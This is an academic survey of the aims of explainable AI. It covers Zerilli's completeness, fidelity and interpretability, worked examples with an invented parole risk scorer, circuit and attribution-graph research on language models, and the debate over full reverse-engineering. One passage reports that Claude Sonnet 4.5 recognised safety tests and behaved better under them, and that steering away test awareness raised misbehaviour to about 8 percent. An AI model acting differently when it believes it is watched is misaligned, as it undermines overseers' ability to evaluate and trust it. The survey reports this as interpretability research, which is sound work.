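# Completeness, fidelity and folk-psychological understanding as aims of explainable AI

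## The three aims and why they come apart

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from patterns in data rather than from steps a programmer wrote. Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use these models to help decide who gets parole, a loan, a diagnosis or a benefit. Some models are simple enough to write on an index card, but others have millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the engineers who trained them cannot trace in any useful way how the facts about a person led to that person's score.

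According to Páez (2019), the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or a decision understandable to its stakeholders, but stakeholders want different things. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, list seven reasons for wanting explanations, most of which concern the people who build or run a model. Their main example is a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It did well on test data but had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Researchers who checked the data concluded that asthmatics had survived more often because doctors treated them early and aggressively. An asthmatic without that care would have received a dangerously low risk score. The researchers found the error because they could see how much each feature (each recorded fact about a patient) contributed to the prediction. Weld and Bansal also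 mention a patient who is told that a kidney has to come out and wants to know why, rather than to debug the model.

Engineers can meet such needs by building a model simple enough to read, or by training whatever model performs best and then using a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of it. The explanation is often a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, either everywhere or, as with the popular method LIME, near a single case. Such an explanation differs from the way the original system operates, as Weld and Bansal point out, and a user cannot easily tell whether it hides something important.

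### Zerilli's three aims

The philosopher John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three aims that researchers pursue when they explain a model's decisions. One is completeness. A complete explanation covers a system's whole architecture and everything the system does with an input. Zerilli pairs completeness with depth, a less demanding standard. A deep explanation describes a system's inner workings, but it may cover only one part of them, such as a handful of parameters.

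Zerilli's second aim, which he calls realism or fidelity, is that an explanation should be faithful to the way the system computes its predictions. "Process fidelity" is a more exact name, since many researchers use "fidelity" for something else. His third aim is interpretability, which means that the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides, can understand the explanation. Zerilli adds that an interpretable explanation will often draw on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what agents do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. He applies "interpretable" only to explanations, while others in the field sometimes apply it to models.

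Zerilli then limits his discussion to explanations that purport to justify a decision, the kind a prisoner would need to appeal against a risk score. All his conclusions depend on this restriction. Such an explanation has to give the prisoner enough information to judge whether the decision was good, but need not show that it was. He treats controlling and improving systems as secondary goals because, he says, most XAI research is about assessing justification. Weld and Bansal's list casts doubt on that claim. The restriction is still reasonable, provided nobody applies his conclusions to engineers looking for a fault. Zerilli himself allows that malfunctions may call for deeper explanations.

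Even within those limits, he expects the aims to conflict. When the model is a neural network (layers of simple units joined by weighted connections), an explanation that a decision subject can understand will most likely be neither complete nor faithful. He argues that understanding may then take priority.

### How far a person can follow a model

Zerilli's expectation rests on a view about opacity, which he sets out by grading the access that different systems allow.

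In Zerilli's scheme, every technical system is at least tractable. A neural network, for example, is a closed set of computable operations, so anyone with the parameters could in principle work through the arithmetic and arrive at the same output. Convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, are only tractable, and Zerilli classes human beings the same way. A system is also intelligible if a trained person can inspect its workings piece by piece, though not all at once. His examples include long lists of if-then rules and random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. A system is fathomable if a person can hold the whole of it in mind and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Simple linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is fathomable. A model that is only tractable is opaque, meaning that people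 cannot follow how it gets from input to output even when they can inspect every parameter.

Zerilli grades models by how many inputs they have and whether they are linear, meaning that each input makes its own separate contribution. A linear model with thousands of inputs is hard to understand only because it strains memory and attention. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on many others, and Zerilli thinks this makes the network, in a sense, opaque in principle. The criterion does not quite fit his examples, because he counts random forests as intelligible even though they are not linear either. So the line between intelligible and merely tractable models is less sharp than his grading suggests.

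The grading draws on a distinction made by David Marr (1977) in *Artificial Intelligence* between what a process computes, and why, and the steps by which it does so. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, has one mathematical theory but several algorithms, including one that runs step by step on a computer and another that uses the optics of coherent light. The theory has to be worked out only once. Marr said that a problem that can be split in this way has a Type 1 theory. Other problems may be solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and he called this kind of account a Type 2 theory. He gave protein folding as a possible example. As a long molecular chain moves about in a liquid, only a few forces matter at any moment, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that ignores some of them is likely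 to fail.

Zerilli classes neural networks as "Type 2 systems". If that is right, a complete explanation of a network exists but is about as complicated as the network, and every shorter one omits something that will eventually matter. Marr's paper only partly supports this classification. His types are types of theory for a problem, and he described them as lying on a spectrum. A network trained to compute Fourier transforms would have a complicated set of weights, but there would still be a Type 1 theory of what it computed. Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists, since a large and clumsy program can obscure it.

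Zerilli attributes one claim to Marr that is not in the 1977 paper, namely that if a phenomenon is too complex even for a Type 2 explanation, people must abandon the hope of understanding it comprehensively. In the paper, Marr advises researchers not necessarily to give up when they fail to find a Type 1 theory, and he allows that they can learn something from the details of a Type 2 solution beyond the solution itself.

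### One scorer, three explanations

An invented case shows that the aims are distinct. A risk scorer flags anyone who has three or more convictions or is under 25. A parole office runs it on 100 people, and three of its staff explain the results.

The first explanation is complete: the scorer flags people who have three or more convictions or are under 25, and nobody else. The second, "being under 25 is enough to be flagged," is true but partial. The third, "it takes a long record as a sign of reoffending," describes the scorer as one would describe a colleague.

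We can test how well the last two predict by treating each as if it were the whole rule and counting three or more convictions as a long record.

| Group | People | Scorer | Prediction from "under 25" | Prediction from "long record" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, three or more convictions | 30 | flag | no flag | flag |
| Under 25, three or more convictions | 10 | flag | flag | flag |
| Under 25, fewer convictions | 10 | flag | flag | no flag |
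| 25 or over, fewer convictions | 50 | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| Predictions that match the scorer | | | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The partial explanation reproduces a clause of the actual rule, yet it predicts worse. Strictly it concerns only the 20 people under 25, and about them it is never wrong; it misses 30 people only when someone stretches it into a full rule. The belief-style explanation predicts better while omitting the age clause altogether. It also credits the scorer with a view about reoffending, where the rule contains nothing but an age and a count of convictions. (Philosophers disagree about whether that is a falsehood or a harmless way of speaking.)

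Which explanation helps depends on who is asking. A 22-year-old with one conviction learns from the age clause exactly what to contest, but cannot use an explanation that cites a long record. The reverse is true for a 40-year-old with four convictions. The 90 percent figure also does not show that all ten misses are young people with short records, who might well have the strongest grounds for complaint.

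An explanation of this scorer can meet all three aims at once, because the full rule takes one sentence, it is exactly what the scorer does, and a prisoner can understand it. The aims start to conflict as models grow. Zerilli's example is a network for predicting reoffending, tiny by current standards, that takes 80 inputs and has three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and there is a single output, the network has 1,364 weights, and a complete explanation has to account for all of them. No prisoner could use that explanation in an appeal, but one short enough to use will leave out most of the network and may misdescribe the rest.

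### Other things that go by the name of completeness

The field's vocabulary makes these distinctions easy to miss. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on measures of explanation quality and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It criticizes the inconsistent use of words such as "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability". "Completeness" also has two precise technical meanings, both different from Zerilli's.

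One sense of completeness applies to feature scores, numbers that express how much each input influenced an output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 scoring methods that simulate removing features to see how the model's behaviour changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call scores complete when they add up to the difference between the model's output F(x) for the given input and its output F(x′) for a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that this property is also called "efficiency".

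Scores can satisfy this rule without showing how a model works. The scorer flags a 22-year-old with four convictions (output 1) but not the baseline, a 40-year-old with none (output 0). The Shapley method, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs, changes the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect. If age changes first, it gets all the credit, and if convictions change first, they do. The average is one half each, which adds up to 1 as the rule requires. If we replace the scorer's "or" with "and", the first change has no effect, so whichever input changes second gets all the credit, and the average is again one half each. The two scorers give different outputs for 40 of the 100 people, yet this person's scores are the same for both and, in the technical sense, complete.

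Sundararajan and colleagues want scores to ignore inner workings. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, any two networks that give the same outputs on all inputs must get identical scores, even if they are built differently. Such scores cannot reveal the architecture that a complete explanation in Zerilli's sense would describe.

The other technical meaning comes from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains neural networks by finding the internal parts and connections that produce their behaviour. Its researchers look for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that carry out a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, components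 that move information between words. When they replaced the activity of the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues did not think that was enough. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and gives its answer if either one is active. An explanation that names only one of them reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but misses half the mechanism. Similarly, for the ten people who are under 25 and have three or more convictions, either half of the scorer's rule gives the same result as the whole rule. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if it still behaves like the full model when researchers knock the same parts out of both. In symbols, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit C, where M is the full model and F measures performance.

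There are far too many subsets to check them all, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole families of heads produced only small gaps. A search that added parts to K one at a time to widen the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, against a full-model score of 3.56, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The model did have the kind of redundancy they feared. When they disabled the heads that normally copy the name into the answer, performance fell by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead.

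Later work still uses the term "completeness" but tests it less strictly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by disabling the whole circuit at once and checking how much performance remains. The best possible score is 0, and the formula doesn't require a search through subsets. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses the term for whether the circuit's parts still do their job on prompts that weren't used to select them. All these tests cover one task at a time, so a circuit that passed them all would give a deep explanation of the model but far from a complete one.

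### Fidelity to outputs and fidelity to process

"Fidelity" causes more confusion because its meanings are more similar. Zerilli uses it to mean faithfulness to the way a system computes, citing a 2018 survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites the same survey for a different meaning, the degree to which an explanation mimics a model's decisions. The first is process fidelity: whether the explanation correctly describes how the model arrives at its outputs. The second is output fidelity: how often the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. The 70 and 90 percent in the scorer's table are output fidelities.

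For models that output probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability g(X) and the model's f(X) over a stated distribution of inputs. The choice of distribution can greatly affect the result. For example, the "long record" explanation matches the scorer in all 80 cases among people aged 25 or over, but in 10 of 20 among those under 25.

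Neither kind of fidelity measures accuracy about the world. The scorer's table does not show who went on to reoffend, and an explanation could match a useless scorer perfectly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks. Several closely matched their networks' outputs but did not capture the networks' predictive advantage, and they predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

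Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a reoffending prediction with an explanation attached and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should play no part in testing faithfulness. That seems right for process fidelity, but it doesn't settle whether process fidelity is what a decision subject needs.

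Output fidelity is the easier kind to measure because it requires only the model's outputs, but models with the same outputs can use different processes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Taken strictly, this assumption is false. A second scorer might award one point for being under 25 and one for having three or more convictions, and flag anyone with at least one point. It would agree with the original about every possible person but follow a different procedure. A third might store only the names of the 50 people flagged so far. It would match the original on all 100 people but have no basis for scoring the next prisoner. Marr had made the same point about human vision in 1977, when he wrote that a theory of which textures people can tell apart might very often predict their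 performance correctly even though the true explanation was quite different.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large the gap can be in practice. It compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, it measured how closely their answers agreed and then, by deleting one sentence at a time, how closely they agreed on which sentences affected the answer. The median agreement, measured as a squared correlation from 0 to 1, was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. Part of the difference arises because models are right about the same questions. Among cases that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher for the effects of deletion than for the answers. Deleting sentences also tests the models only from the outside, so it gets closer to their process than comparing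 answers does but doesn't describe the mechanism.

The difficulty remains when researchers examine the model's internals. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit can agree with the full model on a given input but compute a vastly different function on all other inputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is the closest available check on whether the two run the same algorithm, but nobody can carry it out in full on a circuit of realistic size.

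## The case for completeness and depth

An engineer responsible for a risk scorer, unlike a prisoner contesting a score, may have to repair the model, change one behaviour without disrupting the others, and judge how it will treat inputs that nobody has tried. People who put completeness or depth first argue that these tasks require an account of how the model works. Their argument is stronger for depth than for completeness, because most of the successes they point to came from understanding one part of a model well.

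Philosophers of science debated how much an explanation should contain long before large neural networks existed. In 1981, Peter Railton proposed that every explanation of an event has an "ideal explanatory text" behind it, a full account of the causes and laws that brought the event about. Nobody writes out such a text, but a real explanation gives people information about what it would contain. On this view, the more of that information an explanation gives, the better it is, so completeness is the standard even where no one can reach it.

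Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that more details improve an explanation only if they are relevant to what somebody wants explained, which is always why one thing happened rather than another. They consider an explanation complete if it contains all the relevant factors and nothing else. A printout of every parameter in a network would fail this standard as an explanation of one output, since many of the parameters may make no difference to that output.

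In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that an explanation is better when it leaves out details that the outcome did not depend on. He starts from a detailed causal account and removes each such detail or makes it less specific. If the invented scorer, which flags anyone who has three or more convictions or is under 25, flags a 22-year-old with one conviction, his method replaces the exact age with "under 25", because the result would have been the same at 21 or 23. It also removes the conviction, which made no difference to the result. Strevens would consider the remaining fact, that the person is under 25, close to the whole explanation, whereas Railton would call it a fragment.

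### Depth as the range of questions answered

Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward measure depth differently, by how many questions of the form "what if things had been different?" an explanation can answer. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies their account to machine learning. Suppose a model b gives the output b(X₁) for the input X₁. An explanation of that output is a generalization G that meets two conditions:

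- G gives the model's output for X₁, within a chosen margin of error.
- G also gives the model's output, within that margin, for at least one other input X₂ where the model's output is different.

The second condition requires the rule to cover cases on both sides of the boundary between outcomes. Some popular methods don't meet it. LORE, for example, might explain a refused loan with the rule "under 26, a clerk, income 800, no car: deny" and add separately that an income above 900 would lead to approval. Neither statement covers an applicant who earns 850. A counterfactual on its own ("with an income of 900 you would have got the loan") has a similar weakness, because the applicant has to guess the rule behind it.

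Under this definition, the rule "flag people under 25 and nobody else" explains the scorer's decision about the 22-year-old with one conviction, because it correctly predicts that the scorer flags this person and would not do so if they were 30. The rule "flag people with a long record and nobody else" doesn't explain the decision, because it wrongly predicts no flag, even though it matches the scorer for 90 of the 100 people and the age rule matches it for only 70. For a 40-year-old with four convictions, the long-record rule explains the decision and the age rule doesn't. High output fidelity across a population therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule explains a given person's score.

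When several rules qualify, Buijsman ranks them by explanatory depth, by which he means the reach of a generalization. Zerilli uses "depth" for how far an explanation goes into the machinery. One of Buijsman's criteria is accuracy, which he measures as the average of (G(X) − b(X))² over the inputs. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the error over the 100 people is 0 for the scorer's full rule, 0.1 for the long-record rule and 0.3 for the age rule.

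Accuracy can't be the only criterion. A table listing every combination of age and convictions with its output would also have an error of 0, but it would be a poor explanation. Buijsman therefore prefers abstract variables. "Under 25" is more abstract than "aged 22", since being 22 implies being under 25 but not the reverse. "Under 25" also covers a 23-year-old.

An explanation can be too abstract, as Buijsman shows with a pigeon that pecks at red things. "It saw something red" explains a peck better than "it saw something scarlet". It also explains the peck better than "it met something stimulating", even though that covers every case in which the pigeon pecks. "Something stimulating" here means something red, food, a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the cerebellum. So Buijsman also wants variables to be specific, meaning they should leave out whatever was irrelevant to the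 case.

This creates a problem for completeness, because the scorer's full rule has the same "or" in it, and its clause about convictions played no part in flagging the 22-year-old. Buijsman doesn't say how to weigh the full rule's greater accuracy against the age clause's greater specificity. He does say that a small decision tree might explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one.

His last criterion, breadth, favours explanations that apply to more than one model. One image classifier recognised a fish, the tench, by the fingers of the people holding it, because anglers like to pose with their catch. The training data linked fingers with tench, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve accuracy. This explanation covers similar errors too, and Buijsman thinks it explains why a hiring system for engineers rejected women. It also suggests adding pictures of tench without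 fingers, a repair that doesn't require a map of the network's internal parts.

Buijsman's account gives engineers a reason to look for far-reaching rules, but not yet a reason to examine the model's internals, because a rule relating inputs to outputs could in principle answer every what-if question about inputs. The reasons to examine the internals are that some questions are not about inputs, such as what would happen if somebody removed a component, and that it is difficult to know whether a rule that has held so far will hold for the next input.

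### What testing from outside leaves open

Medicine seems to show that people can rely on something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism, and some treatments they chose on theoretical grounds harmed patients. The ethicist Alex John London, whose argument Buijsman discusses in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), concludes from these cases that we should judge AI models as we judge drugs, by whether they work in trials.

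Buijsman replies that a drug is not a decision, and that doctors can give reasons for prescribing it. His point about unusual cases matters more to an engineer. Even a model that is accurate on average will do worse on outliers. Software can warn that an input is unlike the training data, but the warning does not show whether the model handled that input sensibly. Someone who knows the subject and can see how the model processed the case might be able to tell. Buijsman fairly adds that whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

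Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use this gap to argue for depth. They describe ordinary XAI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers match one method to one kind of user with one question. LIME can help somebody choose between two classifiers, and a counterfactual can show an applicant what to change. But such results don't explain how a trained network is organised, so they give little guidance about new situations. Testing can't provide that guidance either, because there are too many possible inputs. Kästner and Crook note that under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to understand what those systems can and cannot do.

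Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study a neural network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and intervening on those parts to check. Biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of this work, but Kästner and Crook think networks are easier to study because researchers know every connection weight and can run any experiment they like.

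Their example of what piecemeal methods miss is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map of influential pixels would highlight the label without explaining why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and text. Knowing this made it easy to predict how CLIP would respond to other written labels.

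Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Filters that respond to simple edges feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. One of the team then used this description to set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test because a false description would probably have failed it, which makes the result much better evidence than a plausible story about what some neurons seem to do.

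These cases only partly support Kästner and Crook's call for "holistic" explanations, which capture the whole functional structure of a trained model. The CLIP finding concerns one kind of neuron, and the curve circuit is a small part of one network. The cases show that a deep explanation of a part can improve prediction. Kästner and Crook accept that useful explanations need not go down to every parameter, and that the effort may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

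### Tracing one behaviour through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues did this kind of research on a language model, studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. A person could find the missing name by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice (John) and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues asked whether the network does something similar. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

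They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. For each attention head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with what it would have contributed if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the clue, which is the repeated name. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that head mattered.

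Three heads near the end of the network place, on average, 59 percent of their attention on the right name, so they draw most of their information from that word. They then copy the name to the output. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated the heads attending perfectly to one name after another. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

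Path patching one stage further back showed that the name movers attend to Mary and not to John because four heads suppress attention to "John". These four depend on other heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. So the main parts of the circuit correspond to the three steps that a person might follow.

Someone reasoning from the task alone would not have predicted other parts of the circuit. A separate group of heads detects the repeated name by a second route, although one might have seemed enough. Two heads work against the right answer, lowering the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong. The backup heads are also unexpected, and would frustrate an engineer who tried to change the model's behaviour by disabling the name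 movers.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, or whether it does the task about as well as the full model, and for completeness under knockouts. Because the full model would pass both tests perfectly, they added a test for minimality, which requires that the circuit contain no parts irrelevant to the task. Completeness and minimality together come close to Craver and Kaplan's standard of including all the relevant factors and nothing else.

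Minimality is hard to test when a model has backup heads, because removing one head may have no visible effect if another takes over. Researchers therefore have to look for a set of other parts whose removal exposes the head's contribution. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria support their explanation but also reveal gaps. Their circuit did much better than a naive one that also passed the faithfulness test, but it failed the hardest checks, with a large completeness gap in the worst case.

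Even a perfect score would have left much unexplained. GPT-2 also contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process the information at each word after the attention heads have moved it. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running but did not analyse them. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them left the model unable to do the task. Their explanation also covers only the choice between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, counts a success when the model's next word is the right name, and by that standard GPT-2 small succeeded on 79.7 percent of prompts. An engineer who wanted to fix the failures on the other fifth would need to know more than the circuit explains.

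### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so naming neurons one by one explains little. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from "features", units of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".

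The second network is trained to minimize the squared error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs plus a penalty for using many features at once. A larger penalty leaves researchers fewer features to read but usually increases the error. Ameisen and colleagues then replaced the MLPs with the second network and called the result a replacement model.

The replacement model is not a very accurate surrogate for the original. On an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original for 50 percent of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 percent confident. Still, a model that differs from the original on half of these prompts cannot stand in for it.

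Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. At each layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the reproduction. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the words each head draws on, at their values in the original model. After these corrections, the two models agree exactly on that prompt. But the corrections guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones. Worse features would produce the same agreement with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the corrected model may still use different mechanisms from the original.

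The attribution graph is a diagram of how this corrected model reaches its output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph includes their influence on the answer but not where it came from.

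Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and arrows that most affect the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method proved good enough.

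Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to a feature for "DAG". To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for a word in the original model, which weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing the model's attention patterns, which their method takes as given.

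The advantage of this method over an ordinary surrogate is that researchers can see how large the error terms are and where they enter. Its main limitation for engineers is that each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to identify connections that hold for all prompts, but they found many strong connections between features that are never active together, so those connections never affect what the model does. Filtering them out only partly helped. Other researchers have since made the method easier to use, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open software library for it, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

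### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

In December 2025 a group at Google DeepMind, including Arthur Conmy, who had helped trace the GPT-2 circuit, announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing tasks that matter for safety and judging research by progress on them. It gives several reasons for the change. Backup mechanisms make the results of knockout experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems work through long chains of steps and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. The methods that break a model's activity into features leave a large error that "shows no signs of going away".

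They had spent much of 2024 on such methods. They reduced the error, but could not say how useful a reduction was if some error remained. They had also predicted that classifiers built on readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

Nanda and colleagues' leading example is a repair to a safety test. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a 0 percent rate of harmful behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to derive a "steering vector" for awareness of being tested, then subtracted that vector while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the researchers had only a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model.

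This is a serious counterexample to the claim that control requires a full account of how a model works, but it does not show that understanding is dispensable. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is making sure that the changed behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. They also report that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing the same misbehaviour. It is hard to know which result to believe without knowing what each vector changes.

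Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing to aim at full understanding. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning, and future models will probably differ from today's.

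Gao's evidence of progress comes from models trained to have few connections. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and omits the MLPs. In the sparser models, Gao and colleagues explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test is also harder, because they replace the parts outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages from similar sentences, which preserved the grammar. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a model built to be explained is easier to explain. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest existing tests. He takes this as a sign that the field can measure its progress, but it also shows that a complete explanation is still far off.

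Critics of the pragmatic view object to its idea of how science advances. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their discoveries would be. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later the same month, proposes instead to train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and to let people question the assistant. The assistant might come to understand the model completely, but its users would not, and they would have to test its answers by experiment.

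The dispute is still unsettled. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the pragmatic camp at 30 to 60 full-time researchers. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the pragmatic position appealing but "quietly broken", and supporters of the ambitious programme were still holding workshops in 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) accepts the complaint that many learned features are neither interpretable nor useful, yet calls for deeper checks on mechanisms because models' own accounts of their reasoning are unreliable. The two camps disagree mainly about what additional researchers should work on, and Nanda and colleagues say explicitly that ambitious research should not stop.

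### Whether anyone could grasp a complete account

A complete explanation of a large network might be as hard to understand as the network itself, in which case engineers would gain nothing from it. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to go through the parameters one at a time. Networks contain recurring patterns that involve many parameters, so a description of the patterns can be far shorter than a list of the weights. The curve circuit's 50,000 parameters carry out an algorithm that takes a few English sentences to describe. Researchers can also automate some of the work.

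How well this reply works depends on what it means to grasp a system, and Speith and colleagues regard the lack of clarity about this as an obstacle for the whole field. If it means holding everything in mind at once, nobody can grasp a large network. Engineers don't understand aircraft that way either. They understand each part when they need to and rely on colleagues and documents for the rest, which is roughly what Zerilli means by an intelligible system. An explanation of this kind could be complete even if no one person ever held all of it in mind.

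A commenter on Gao's essay raises a difficulty for this answer as well. Suppose an engineer has unlimited time and looks up only the parts that bear on one question. To be certain of the answer, the engineer still has to know that no structure elsewhere in the network would change it. The backup heads in GPT-2 are an example of such a structure, since they stay inactive until something else fails. The commenter concludes that people will have to settle for answers that are probably right, and doubts that this counts as full understanding.

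The difficulty matters more for some of the engineer's tasks than for others. An engineer repairing a known fault may only need to understand the parts that cause it and then check that the repair worked. But to promise that a model will behave well on inputs nobody has tried, the engineer has to rule out surprises from every part, and an explanation that is deep but incomplete is not enough for that. A short summary is not enough either, because there are proofs that an explanation much simpler than its model must be wrong about some inputs.

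Even small models can be hard to understand. A January 2026 post that links to Gao's essay is titled *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*. Those models are about as big as Zerilli's imaginary network for predicting reoffending, which has 1,364 weights. Anyone could print all the numbers on a few sheets of paper without learning what they do.

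## The case for fidelity to the model

If people cannot understand a network with 1,364 weights, they might do better with another kind of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, rather than train opaque models and explain them afterwards. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes.

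### Rudin's argument against surrogates

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, using "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. A surrogate that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so if people still need the opaque model, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who don't know which ones can't trust any of them or the opaque model.

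The first step works for a surrogate that covers every case, but not for every explanation. "Being under 25 is enough to be flagged" omits half of the invented scorer's rule, yet it is true of everyone. The second step is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular person. If the scorer flags someone and the surrogate doesn't, the explanation has plainly failed. Finding out whether two models reached the same result in the same way is much harder.

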